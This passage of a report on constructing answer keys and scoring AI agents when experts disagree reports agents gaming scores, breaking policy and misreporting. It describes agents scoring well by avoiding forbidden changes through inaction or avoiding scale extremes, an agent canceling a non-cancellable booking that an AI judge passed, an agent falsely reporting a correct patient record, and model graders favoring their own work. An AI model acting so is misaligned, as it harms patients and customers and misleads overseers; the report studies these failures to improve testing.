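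Results on real data are less clear. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) used a variant that gives partial credit when the right answer is uncertain, and measured how much the ranking of AI systems changed when some raters were left out. On a benchmark where raters were unanimous only 16.6% of the time, the ranking changed less than with majority vote. On two benchmarks with more agreement there was no difference, and on a small set of medical summaries majority vote was slightly steadier. The model estimates a table for every rater, so it needs many ratings from each. Pullin and colleagues point out that with few ratings, the standard algorithm often estimates that an expert never makes a particular kind of error, which is rarely plausible.

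### When most of the experts share an error

The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that experts make errors independently, and it can do badly when they don't. Suppose 30 of the healthy patients have a harmless scar that B and C both mistake for pneumonia, while A recognizes it. Only B and C flag these patients, so that row of the table grows from 9 to 39 patients, about six of whom are sick.

The algorithm ends up giving these 39 patients a 98% chance of pneumonia, which treats the shared error as the truth. A, the one expert who avoided the error, now seems to have missed these cases, so A's estimated hit rate falls from about 90% to 60%. B seems so reliable that the 16 patients whom only B flagged get a 60% chance, though only about two of them are sick.

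The hospital couldn't detect this from how well the model fits. With three experts and a yes-or-no question, the model adjusts seven numbers (the share of sick patients, three hit rates and three false-alarm rates). The eight counts must add up to 1,000, so only seven are independent, and the wrong model reproduces all eight exactly. More experts would make some violations visible, but not an error that nearly all of them make.

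Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that works without knowing the right answers. They put a claim and its opposite to each judge separately, and a judge who accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both statements, they share an error. B and C would pass this test because they misread the scar the same way every time. So the hospital needs some cases whose answers it knows from another source, such as a CT scan, and these should include the kinds of patients it suspects the experts misjudge.

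### Getting the experts to talk

Experts who discuss a case can point out things that the others missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much this adds when doctors check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final grades listed as moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

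The researchers also looked at why a vote among three general ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' consensus. In 36% of these disagreements, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Artifacts such as dust on the lens caused another 20%. People readily correct such errors once shown them. The discussions also revealed that some of the specialists had been using a different rule for a related condition, swelling at the center of the retina, and a vote can't settle which rule is right.

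Errors in the answer key based on the specialists' votes had also hidden most of the benefit of training the AI model on sharper images. When the researchers scored the model against those votes, the sharper images seemed to make less than 1% difference at detecting mild or worse disease. When they scored it against the answers the specialists had discussed, the same change raised its performance from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

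The catch figures are biased somewhat toward discussion, because Krause and colleagues judged the votes against the discussed answers. The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so if all three overlooked the same damage, their wrong answer counted as correct.

Discussion can also stop the experts from judging independently. If B and C defer to A, the panel will make A's decisions at a cost of 115, compared with 59 for a vote. If A and B defer to C because C is the most senior, the cost is 257. In either case the panel will report full agreement, and a reader of the key can't tell whether evidence changed anyone's mind.

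### Delphi and the RAND/UCLA method

The Delphi method is meant to let experts share information without this pressure. RAND, an American research organization, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In the traditional form, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. They usually don't know who gave which answer, so rank and confidence have less influence.

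The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method combines rounds of this kind with a meeting. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) calls a procedure appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. Researchers first review the evidence and write a list of detailed patient descriptions. One describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two heart arteries, pumping strength within a given range, and low to moderate surgical risk.

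Each panelist first rates the procedure for each description at home, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The panelists then meet for a day or two, see how their ratings compare with the group's, discuss the differences and rate everything again individually. The moderator doesn't push for consensus. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from misunderstanding and fatigue.

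The procedure is rated appropriate if the panel's median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, the result is uncertain whatever the median. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the usual rule for disagreement. A panel of 8 to 10 disagrees if at least three members chose 1 to 3 and at least three chose 7 to 9. For larger panels, the threshold is four or five members at each end.

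Suppose nine panelists give ratings of 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, but three people are at the low end and six at the high end, so the procedure is rated uncertain. With ratings of 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, the median is also 7, but the procedure is rated appropriate because no one is at the low end. A majority vote would have approved the procedure in both cases.

Researchers used the method early on to judge records of past treatment. Fitch and colleagues report that areas with more surgery generally did not have a higher share of inappropriate surgery, contrary to what researchers had suspected, and that doctors in one area could overuse and underuse a procedure at the same time. Comparing rates between areas, as studies of practice variation do, would not have revealed this.

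The panel rates alternatives such as bypass surgery and angioplasty separately, so both can be appropriate for the same patient. This suits an answer key that lists several acceptable actions, though scoring an agent against such a key raises other problems. The "uncertain" label is less helpful because it covers three different situations. If benefits and harms are about equal, the key can accept either action. If the panelists couldn't judge, the case probably doesn't belong in the test. If they disagreed, someone needs to find out why. The individual ratings and reasons are therefore worth keeping along with the final label.

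### Decisions with several steps

An agent's task often involves a series of decisions, and taking a majority vote on each one can produce an answer key that every expert on the panel would reject. Suppose three physicians plan pain relief for the same patient. There are three drugs, any two of which are safe together, but all three at once could stop her breathing. The first physician would prescribe drugs 1 and 2, the second drugs 2 and 3, and the third drugs 1 and 3. Each drug gets two votes out of three, so the key would include all three drugs.

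The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that a better voting rule can't fully solve this kind of problem. Suppose a patient should go home with antibiotics if and only if she has pneumonia and is well enough to be treated at home.

| | Pneumonia? | Well enough for home? | Home with antibiotics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physician 2 | Yes | No | No |
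| Physician 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each physician's answers are consistent, the majority answers taken together are not. List and Pettit proved that for questions linked in this way, no rule for combining answers can do all of the following: accept any mix of individually consistent opinions, give each expert an equal say, decide every question in the same way using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

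Whoever writes the key has to give up one of these. One option is to have the experts vote only on the facts and work out the action from the result. Here, that means sending the patient home with antibiotics, although two of the three physicians opposed it. This makes sense if the experts judge the facts well and the organization is confident in the rule that connects the facts to the action. It would not have helped with the pain relief, where the physicians disagreed about the actions themselves.

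Another option is to treat each expert's whole plan as a single answer. Each physician writes a complete plan, and the others say whether they could defend it. Every plan in the key then comes from someone who thought it through. This takes more time, and long plans will rarely match exactly, so there may be no majority for any plan. Voting between pairs of plans doesn't always help, because a majority can prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A.

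Even without a formal vote, the most common action at each step may not form a sensible sequence if different experts handled different steps in the log. This also matters for agents that learn from such logs.

### An answer key from a supercomputer help desk

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) built an answer key from real questions to the support chatbot of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers for scientists. Three scientists labeled 150 of the chatbot's turns, and a fourth settled disagreements. The labels record what went wrong, such as missing documentation, a failed search for a document that existed, or a broken tool, but not what the chatbot should have replied. The researchers used them to test a program that diagnoses the chatbot's failures.

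The scientists also had to explain any correction they made to the program's diagnosis, and the researchers used these explanations to improve the program. They kept the labels fixed while doing so, and set aside 52 of the turns to check that the improvements carried over to them. The program's agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 turns, and from 35 to 40 of the 52. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning altered 9 or 11 of 171 diagnoses, so the gain of five turns is not strong evidence that the improvements carried over.

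This key is more realistic than one made from invented questions, but it contains less expert agreement than you might expect from the number of scientists, because about two-thirds of the 150 turns got a label from only one of them. The scientists also saw the program's diagnosis and the evidence for it before giving their own. This probably saved time, but it may have made them more likely to agree with the program that their labels were supposed to test.

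Jiang and colleagues also found that the log's "complete" flag was an unreliable record of success. Among 2,211 support ticket threads, 18% of those marked complete were not resolved, while 319 resolved threads were never marked complete. An answer key that treated the flag as the outcome would have rewarded an agent for closing tickets without solving the problem.

### Auditing the key when an agent disagrees

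The methods described so far all produce a fixed key. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) propose in *DeepFact* that the key be revised whenever an AI system gives a good reason, a method they call audit-then-score. Experts label the cases first. An AI system then answers them and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the key. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons behind the existing answer and changes the key if the system's evidence is stronger. The testers score the system only after this audit.

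The researchers tried this with PhD-level specialists who checked claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of these right. After auditing the arguments of three increasingly capable AI systems in turn, they reached 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

The 60.8% score mainly reflects how hard it is to notice a planted error in a long technical report, not how often experts are wrong in general. The researchers had altered 120 of the 143 claims to make them false, so a specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Among the ordinary claims in the test, only 27% lacked support. The low score is still worrying for an answer key, because an expert who overlooks a planted error will mark a false claim as correct.

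The first audit shows what the specialists did with the AI's arguments:

| Specialist at first | AI system | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones, though the AI system misled them on four claims they had got right. When the specialists and the AI system both started out wrong, the audit never corrected the error. Later systems caught some of these errors, so the key kept improving, but any error that the experts share with every system will stay in the key.

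The three audits together also took less of the experts' time than the original labeling, which accounted for 65.5% of the time they spent on the test set. This was because the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182 in the audits. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round would have produced a final accuracy of 89.5%, nearly as high as with auditing all of them.

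An answer key that changes in response to AI systems could drift toward the answers those systems tend to give. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the key whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its answers, and they label every published score with the version of the key used.

The choice of which answers to audit can also bias the score. If auditors review only the answers where the AI system disagrees with the key, every change they accept turns one of the system's errors into a correct answer, so its score can never go down. Answers that the system and the key both get wrong still count as correct. Testers can reduce this bias by also auditing a random sample of the agreements, without telling the auditors which are which.

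## Scoring an agent when more than one answer is defensible

An organization with an answer key still needs a rule for turning an agent's decisions into a score. Most rules give similar results when every case has one defensible answer, but when many cases have several, the same decisions can earn full marks under one rule and poor marks under another.

### Four rules and five agents

Suppose ten physicians each decide what to do with four patients who may have pneumonia. They can admit the patient, treat her at home with the hospital's standard antibiotic, order a scan first, or send her home untreated and call her the next day. A separate group of physicians reviews the choices and the reasons for them, then lists the actions it could defend and the actions that no physician should take.

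| Patient | Choices of the ten physicians | Acceptable set | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: severely ill | Admit 10 | Admit | Treat at home, wait |
| 2: clear signs, fairly well | Treat 7, scan 3 | Treat, scan | None |
| 3: faint signs | Treat 5, wait 4, scan 1 | Treat, wait | None |
| 4: faint signs, allergic to the antibiotic | Scan 6, wait 2, treat 2 | Scan, wait | Treat |

The two physicians who would have treated patient 4 had overlooked the allergy in her file. The one who would have scanned patient 3 had misread an old X-ray.

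The hospital gives the same cases to five agents and scores them in four ways. Matching counts how often an agent picks the physicians' most popular choice. Membership counts how often its choice falls in the acceptable set. A forbidden list counts the forbidden actions it takes. Overlap measures how closely its choices follow the spread of the physicians' choices:

overlap = sum over all actions of the smaller of (agent's share, physicians' share).

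An agent that always treats patient 2 has an overlap of 70% on that case, because 70% of the physicians would do the same. To reach 100%, it would have to treat her in 70% of repeated runs and order a scan in the other 30%.

| Agent | Choices for patients 1 to 4 | Matching | Membership | Overlap | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Admit, treat, treat, scan | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 70% | 0 |
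| N | Admit, scan, wait, wait | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 48% | 0 |
| P | Admit, treat, treat, treat | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 60% | 1 |
| R | Random, in the physicians' proportions | 2.8 of 4 | 3.7 of 4 | 100% | 0.2 |
| S | Scan, scan, scan, scan | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 25% | 0 |

The figures for R are averages over many runs. Matching puts P well ahead of N, although P gives patient 4 a drug she is allergic to and N makes four defensible choices. Overlap puts R first, even though R gives patient 4 the same drug in one run out of five. The forbidden list can't separate M and N from S, which sends even the severely ill patient for a scan instead of admitting her. Membership gives the most sensible ranking, but only because someone worked out what belonged in each set.

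### Matching the most popular answer

When one answer is much more common than the others, an agent can get a high match rate by always giving that answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 900 did not have pneumonia, so an agent that always answers "no pneumonia" would match a perfect answer key 90% of the time without looking at an X-ray.

Scoring an agent against a single answer treats every mismatch as equally bad. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four AI models on 81 questions from a 2025 conference where breast cancer specialists voted on treatment choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Between 61 and 69 specialists voted on each question. The models picked the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time.

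One of the researchers, an oncologist, then reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models had matched the panel. He attributed the mismatches on 18 questions to gaps in the models' knowledge or reasoning. For example, the models' answers assumed that an immune therapy would work after surgery because it had worked before surgery, although trials had shown otherwise. He considered the models' answers to 14 questions defensible alternatives, and on the other 8 he thought their answers contained a valid point that the panel had underweighted. These classifications are one person's judgment. He also didn't review the questions on which most models agreed with the panel, so he would have missed any error they shared with the panel.

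*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* reports a smaller share of harmless mismatches. The study compared 160 chatbot answers with the majority view of experts, and 68 did not match. Of those, 49 raised a safety concern and 19 did not. The proportion of harmless mismatches evidently varies a lot between fields and between questions, so a tester can't adjust a match rate by a standard amount and has to look at a sample of the mismatches.

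### How wide to make the acceptable set

A wider acceptable set makes the test easier, even for an agent that guesses. Oseledchyk and colleagues also counted how often a model chose either of the panel's two most popular answers. On the 66 questions with at least three options, the models did so 77% to 89% of the time, compared with 54% to 64% under the stricter rule. But random guessing would succeed two times out of three on a question with three options, so a tester should also publish the score that guessing would get under the same key. Under the stricter rule, guessing would have matched the panel on 29.8% of all the questions, and the models together matched it on 58.6%. On questions with only two options, the models scored 65%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

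Counting votes is also a poor way to decide what belongs in the set. For Patient 4, two physicians voted to wait, which was defensible, and two voted for the drug that could have harmed her. Any cutoff based on votes would accept both answers or neither. The group that built the set could tell them apart because it had the physicians' reasons.

An agent can game even a well-made set of acceptable answers, because each case is scored separately. For example, an agent could order a thyroid test for every patient with general weakness and stay within the set, even though it might order far more of these tests than any physician in the hospital. It could also treat similar patients differently without leaving the set, such as by offering scans mostly to men. The hospital can catch both problems by comparing the agent's test and scan rates across groups of cases, as well as scoring each case.

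### Copying the spread of expert answers

Overlap is the right measure for forecasting what practitioners will do, including their mistakes, but it is a strange target for an agent that makes the decisions itself. R gets its perfect score by treating identical patients differently at random (occasion noise) and by repeating the physicians' mistakes as often as they make them. If the ten physicians split because some patients want to avoid scans, an agent should ask the patient what she wants instead of choosing at random.

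A more sensible use is to have the agent choose one action and separately estimate how many experts would agree with it. The hospital could then send contested cases to a physician. This only works if the agent can tell which cases are contested. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found that models roughly reproduced surgeons' ranking of items for inclusion in a reporting standard. But the models tended to endorse everything, so they did not reliably separate the items surgeons agreed on from those they disputed.

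### Forbidden actions

Experts who can't agree on the best action may still agree on what nobody should do, which makes a list of forbidden actions attractive for scoring contested cases. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) shows how well this approach works. The benchmark tests 13 AI models on 97 tasks in which an agent analyzes factory data in several stages. Each stage has a condition that must hold before the next one makes sense. For instance, the agent has to check that a measuring instrument is reliable before it draws conclusions from the measurements. If the check fails, the analyses that depend on it are forbidden.

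Experts can agree that some conduct is unacceptable and still disagree about where unacceptable conduct begins. Three certified quality-improvement specialists reviewed 60 of the agents' decisions without knowing which model had made them. All three found the conduct unacceptable in three situations: one agent compared some machines and then blamed the whole system, another ruled out a cause because a statistical test was not significant, and a third refused to draw a justified conclusion because it had the wrong p-value. But the reviewers gave the same overall verdict on only 45 of the 60 decisions.

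The agents' score depended heavily on how the ban was worded. The automatic score counted a decision as wrong if the agent ran a forbidden calculation, even if its report then set the result aside. By that rule, the agents handled 17% of the failed checks correctly. The specialists, who judged what the reports concluded, put the figure at 50%. In 15 of the 32 failed checks they reviewed that the automatic score had marked as wrong, the agent had withheld the result or used a valid alternative, and the specialists found its conduct acceptable in all 15. Banning agents from relying on a bad result, rather than from calculating it, would have matched the specialists' view more closely.

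Experts can also disagree about cases that narrowly miss a sharp threshold. The industry standard requires an instrument to distinguish at least five categories, and one instrument distinguished only 4.82. The benchmark did not allow further analysis, but two of the three specialists thought the shortfall was too small to rule out a limited analysis. Practitioners may even ignore the standard. In a private collection of reports from real projects, they had applied the five-category rule in only 16 of 63 instrument checks. A list based on the standard would forbid what most of these practitioners did. The organization may be right to insist on the stricter rule, but it should present the rule as its own choice, not as ordinary practice.

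An agent can game a list of forbidden changes by doing nothing. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 tasks in old-fashioned office and medical software, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records, and checked whether each run finished the task and whether it left unwanted changes. With expert-written instructions, GPT-5.4 left no unwanted changes in any run but completed only one task, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 and left unwanted changes in three. A score that counted only unwanted changes would rank GPT-5.4 first.

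DMAIC-Bench guards against this by pairing cases. At 40 points in its tasks, the agent faces the same decision with data that pass the check and with data that fail it, so an agent that always stops gets half of each pair wrong. The models mostly made the opposite error of continuing when they should have stopped. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the data passed and 19% when the data failed. When Peng and colleagues told the models that stopping was allowed, GPT-6 Astra's score on all failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its score on passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. A benchmark with only failed checks would have missed that drop.

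### The ceiling that disagreement imposes

Disagreement among experts limits how high anyone can score when the key holds one answer per case. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 on every case, and the key records the answer of one expert drawn at random. This is what happens when a tester uses an ordinary log. An agent that always chooses the majority answer will match the key 70% of the time, and no agent can do better without knowing which expert handled the case. Another expert drawn from the same group will match it

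0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time, because both have to choose the majority answer or both the minority one.

| Who is answering | Key: one random expert | Key: the majority answer | Key: both answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always picks the majority answer | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Another expert | 58% | 70% | 100% |
| Coin toss between the two answers | 50% | 50% | 100% |

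The agent beats the expert by 12 points in one column and by 30 in another, but neither lead is evidence that the majority is right. When the key comes from a log, the coin toss scores only 8 points below the expert. A tester who didn't know that experts were split might conclude that the expert was barely competent and only slightly better than a coin toss.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, calculated how well experts would score against a key based on the majority answer. If each expert chooses the majority answer with probability p, independently of the others, an expert's expected accuracy is p. An expert has about one chance in 60,000 of getting at least 80 out of 100 cases right when p is 0.6, and a 99% chance when p is 0.9, even though the expert may be equally skilled in both situations.

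They checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labeled each image for 12 findings, and three others had read the same images. Where all five agreed, the other three matched them 95% of the time. Where the five split three to two, the match rate fell to 63%, close to the 60% that the formula predicts.

Mixing the two kinds of cases hid large differences between radiologists and AI models. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a reader catches most of the real findings and raises few false alarms. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the other radiologists scored 0.98 on images where the five radiologists agreed, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 trailed them by more than 22 points. On the three-to-two images, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76. For an enlarged heart, the gap between radiologists and Gemini 3 was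 2 points over all images and 35 points on the images with full agreement.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. This requires no new data if the tester has kept the individual answers. Results for small groups of cases will be erratic, though. For example, with 12 cases and p at 0.6, an expert has a better than one-in-five chance of scoring about 80%.

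Their formula treats experts as interchangeable, but the pneumonia study of veterans' hospitals showed they are not. If experts split because some read X-rays badly, the low ceiling reflects a flawed answer key rather than an ambiguous case. In the ultrasound study, tissue tests identified the best examiner even though the group had split on most of the lumps. Experts can also all agree on a wrong answer. Reporting scores by agreement level shows where a comparison with experts is informative, but a tester who discards the contested cases may lose the ones where skill matters most.

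Publishing the ceiling next to the score also helps readers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this for a benchmark in which models rate the quality of arguments. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. Based on how closely they agreed, the benchmark's makers estimated that the best possible correlation with the experts' average is about 0.85. A reader can then tell that a model at 0.80 has little room left to improve on this measure.

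### How many experts should judge each case

Estimating how experts split on a case takes more experts than most benchmarks use. If a profession would split 70 to 30, most members of a three-person panel will hold the profession's minority view 22% of the time. With five experts the figure is 16%, and with eleven it is 8%. Small panels also miss defensible minority answers. If one physician in five would choose to wait, a panel of three will include no such physician about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and a panel of ten will include none 11% of the time. A tester can partly avoid this by asking each expert both what they would do and which other actions they could defend.

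Readings cost money, so a hospital that can pay for 1,000 of them has to choose between one reading each of 1,000 X-rays and ten readings each of 100. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations at Google that tested such trade-offs, with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item. The simulations measured how reliably each combination could show that one of two models was better.

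The best balance between items and raters depended on the scoring rule. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the score measured how well a model matched the majority answer. When it measured how well a model followed the spread of opinion, only adding raters worked, and testers often needed more than ten per item instead of the usual one to five. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with the right balance, but the wrong balance could give unreliable results even with more ratings.

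These simulations drew on ratings of offensive comments, unsafe chatbot conversations and tweets about jobs. People disagree about these partly because of their values, and thousands of raters were available. A hospital with a dozen radiologists can't hire enough experts for a large panel, and its experts may agree on most cases anyway. It could have two people read every X-ray and send only the ones they disagree on to eight more. That would save money, but it would miss 58% of the cases on which experts split 70 to 30, because two readers give the same answer that often. The hospital should therefore also send the larger panel a random sample of the X-rays the two readers agreed on, to estimate how many contested cases they missed.

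### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have used a form of partial credit for decades. A script concordance test presents a case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The examinee rates how the new information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, or the case for the treatment, from −2 (all but ruled out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (all but certain). *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. The examinee suspects that a cancer has spread to her brain, then learns that a simple CT scan of her head is normal.

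A panel of experts answers the same questions, and an answer earns

credit = share of panelists who chose it / share who chose the most popular answer.

Suppose six of ten panelists choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. An examinee gets 1 point for −1, 0.5 for 0, 0.17 for −2 and nothing for +1 or +2. Another expert whose answers follow the panel's proportions would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77, so experts don't score 100% on this kind of test either.

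McCoy and colleagues turned the format into an AI benchmark of 750 questions from ten medical datasets, with comparison scores from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained physicians. Of the four models in their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The published 2025 version covers ten models, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%. The models equaled or beat students on several of the tests but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how an agent built in late 2026 would do.

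McCoy and colleagues also found that models trained to reason step by step used the extreme answers too often, which they interpreted as overconfidence. They may be right, but critics of script concordance tests had already argued that the scoring penalizes extreme answers for reasons unrelated to skill. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, showed that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. Examinees could raise their scores considerably by never choosing −2 or +2. In the test they reanalyzed, someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the actual examinees.

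Lubarsky and colleagues, who have helped to develop these tests, replied that the reanalysis covered only one test, with a panel of just eight experts. They repeated the exercise on three tests with at least 15 panelists each. This time, always answering 0 scored below the average examinee on all three. It still did far better than random guessing:

| Test | Always 0 | Random guessing | Average examinee |
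|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2 | 35.8 | 59.3 |
| Neurology | 53.2 | 35.9 | 67.9 |
| General surgery | 51.7 | 42.6 | 68.1 |

In radiation oncology, medical students averaged 51.6, slightly less than they would have scored by answering 0 to every question. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a serious threat to the tests. They found no sign that real examinees were answering this way, and they suggest limiting the number of questions whose most popular answer is 0. In the radiation oncology data, cutting these to under 7% of the test brought the always-0 score to at least two standard deviations below the average. However, such a test no longer checks whether someone recognizes irrelevant information, which is a large part of clinical judgment.

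The lack of cheating among students is little reason to expect the same of AI models, because developers can train a model directly on the score. A model that learns to avoid the ends of the scale will score higher without learning any medicine. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, adds that removing the zeros would only teach examinees to avoid 0 instead.

Custers's deeper objection is that the popularity of an answer doesn't make it right. Panelists don't have to explain their choices, so an examinee who sides with the minority loses points without learning why. Defenders can point out that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, general practitioners averaged 70.4 and students 64.9, though there were only 13 general practitioners. This difference is some evidence that the tests measure a skill doctors acquire, but it would also appear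 if doctors picked up one another's habits. Custers would keep the tests for teaching and drop them from exams that decide a student's future. The same division seems reasonable for agents. Developers can use low scores to find questions worth examining, but a hospital shouldn't approve an agent because it scored well.

### Scoring the path or the end state

An agent that takes several steps can reach a good result in a bad way. Suppose two agents prescribe a patient the same drug, which is safe for her, but only one of them checked her file for allergies. A score based on the end state will be the same for both. But the agent that didn't check was lucky, and with enough patients it will harm someone.

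Scoring the path means checking the agent's steps as well as its answer. The crudest method compares them with the steps an expert took, and it has every problem that matching answers has. An agent may read the patient's history before or after the X-ray, and the expert in the log may have opened three files that turned out to be useless.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared ways of scoring agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The benchmark's own method compares the final database with the one a correct agent would leave. Im also had an AI judge read the conversations, as many companies do when they have no correct database to compare with. The two methods agreed on 56.2% of 2,160 conversations, not far above the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time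 when it read a conversation twice, so a company that tested only its consistency would have found nothing wrong.

In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow her to cancel, and the agent canceled it. The database was then wrong and the benchmark failed the agent, but the conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the AI judge passed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had made such a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on how Im set it up, and a stronger model passed 6. When Im gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

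A very simple check did better, catching all 11 cases. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent had made one. But it would pass an agent that canceled the wrong booking, and someone has to know in advance whether each task calls for a change. Eleven cases are also too few to rank the methods precisely.

Scoring the end state can also miss policy violations. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the airline's policy even though the final database was correct. For example, an agent might make a permitted change without first confirming the customer's identity.

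Checking the end state and checking the path work well together if the tester is strict about different things in each. The tester should check directly that the end state falls in an acceptable set, instead of relying on the agent's account. In one of Reintjes and colleagues' runs, an agent reported that it had added a new patient, but it had saved the wrong insurance number. When checking the path, the tester can look for forbidden actions and for a few steps that no competent person would skip, such as checking for allergies, and leave the order and the choice of the other steps to the agent.

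### AI graders

Testers often use an AI model as the grader because checking thousands of paths by hand is slow and many answers are free text, which a script can't compare with an answer key. The AI judge in Im's study was consistent but still missed what mattered most, and results from harder kinds of judgment are no more reassuring.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, while the estimate for a human was 77%. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower. Guessing can score anywhere between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so these results don't show that models are getting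 worse, but they also give no reason to assume that a newer model is a better judge of research.

Models may also favor their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, yet they preferred their own output to better work by people. If a company lets an agent's underlying model grade the agent against human experts, the result may favor the agent even when the experts' work is better.

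Grading with a model from a different company removes the direct conflict of interest but doesn't make the grades accurate. Peng and colleagues had three models fill in the same questionnaire as their human specialists, for the same 60 decisions. One question was whether the agent's report had relied on invalid evidence. For the 40 decisions in which a check had failed, the majority of specialists answered yes in 45%, compared with 72% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini, the only one of the three not also being tested as an agent, agreed with the specialists least.

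A tester can correct for a grader's errors after measuring them on a sample that experts have also graded. Let the sensitivity be the share of bad reports that the grader catches and the specificity be the share of good reports that it passes. Then

true rate = (grader's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

GPT-6 Astra caught every bad report but passed only half of the good ones. Its 72% therefore corresponds to (0.72 + 0.5 − 1) / (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 44%, almost exactly the specialists' figure. The close fit is expected because the error rates come from the same 40 decisions. On new cases, the correction works only if the grader's error rates stay the same, and they could change with the kind of task or the agent under test. The correction also adjusts only the overall rate and does not identify which verdicts are wrong.

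The three models were more useful for saving the specialists' time. They all agreed on 34 of the 60 decisions, and matched the specialists on 88% of those. A tester could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the other 26 decisions to people, which would roughly halve the reading. About one in eight of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong, so Peng and colleagues consider this good enough for sorting cases but not for estimating how often agents misbehave. Forbidden actions that could do serious harm are better checked directly in the records or by a human reader, since those are the errors Im's AI judge missed.

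## Training on expert records: what imitation can and cannot deliver

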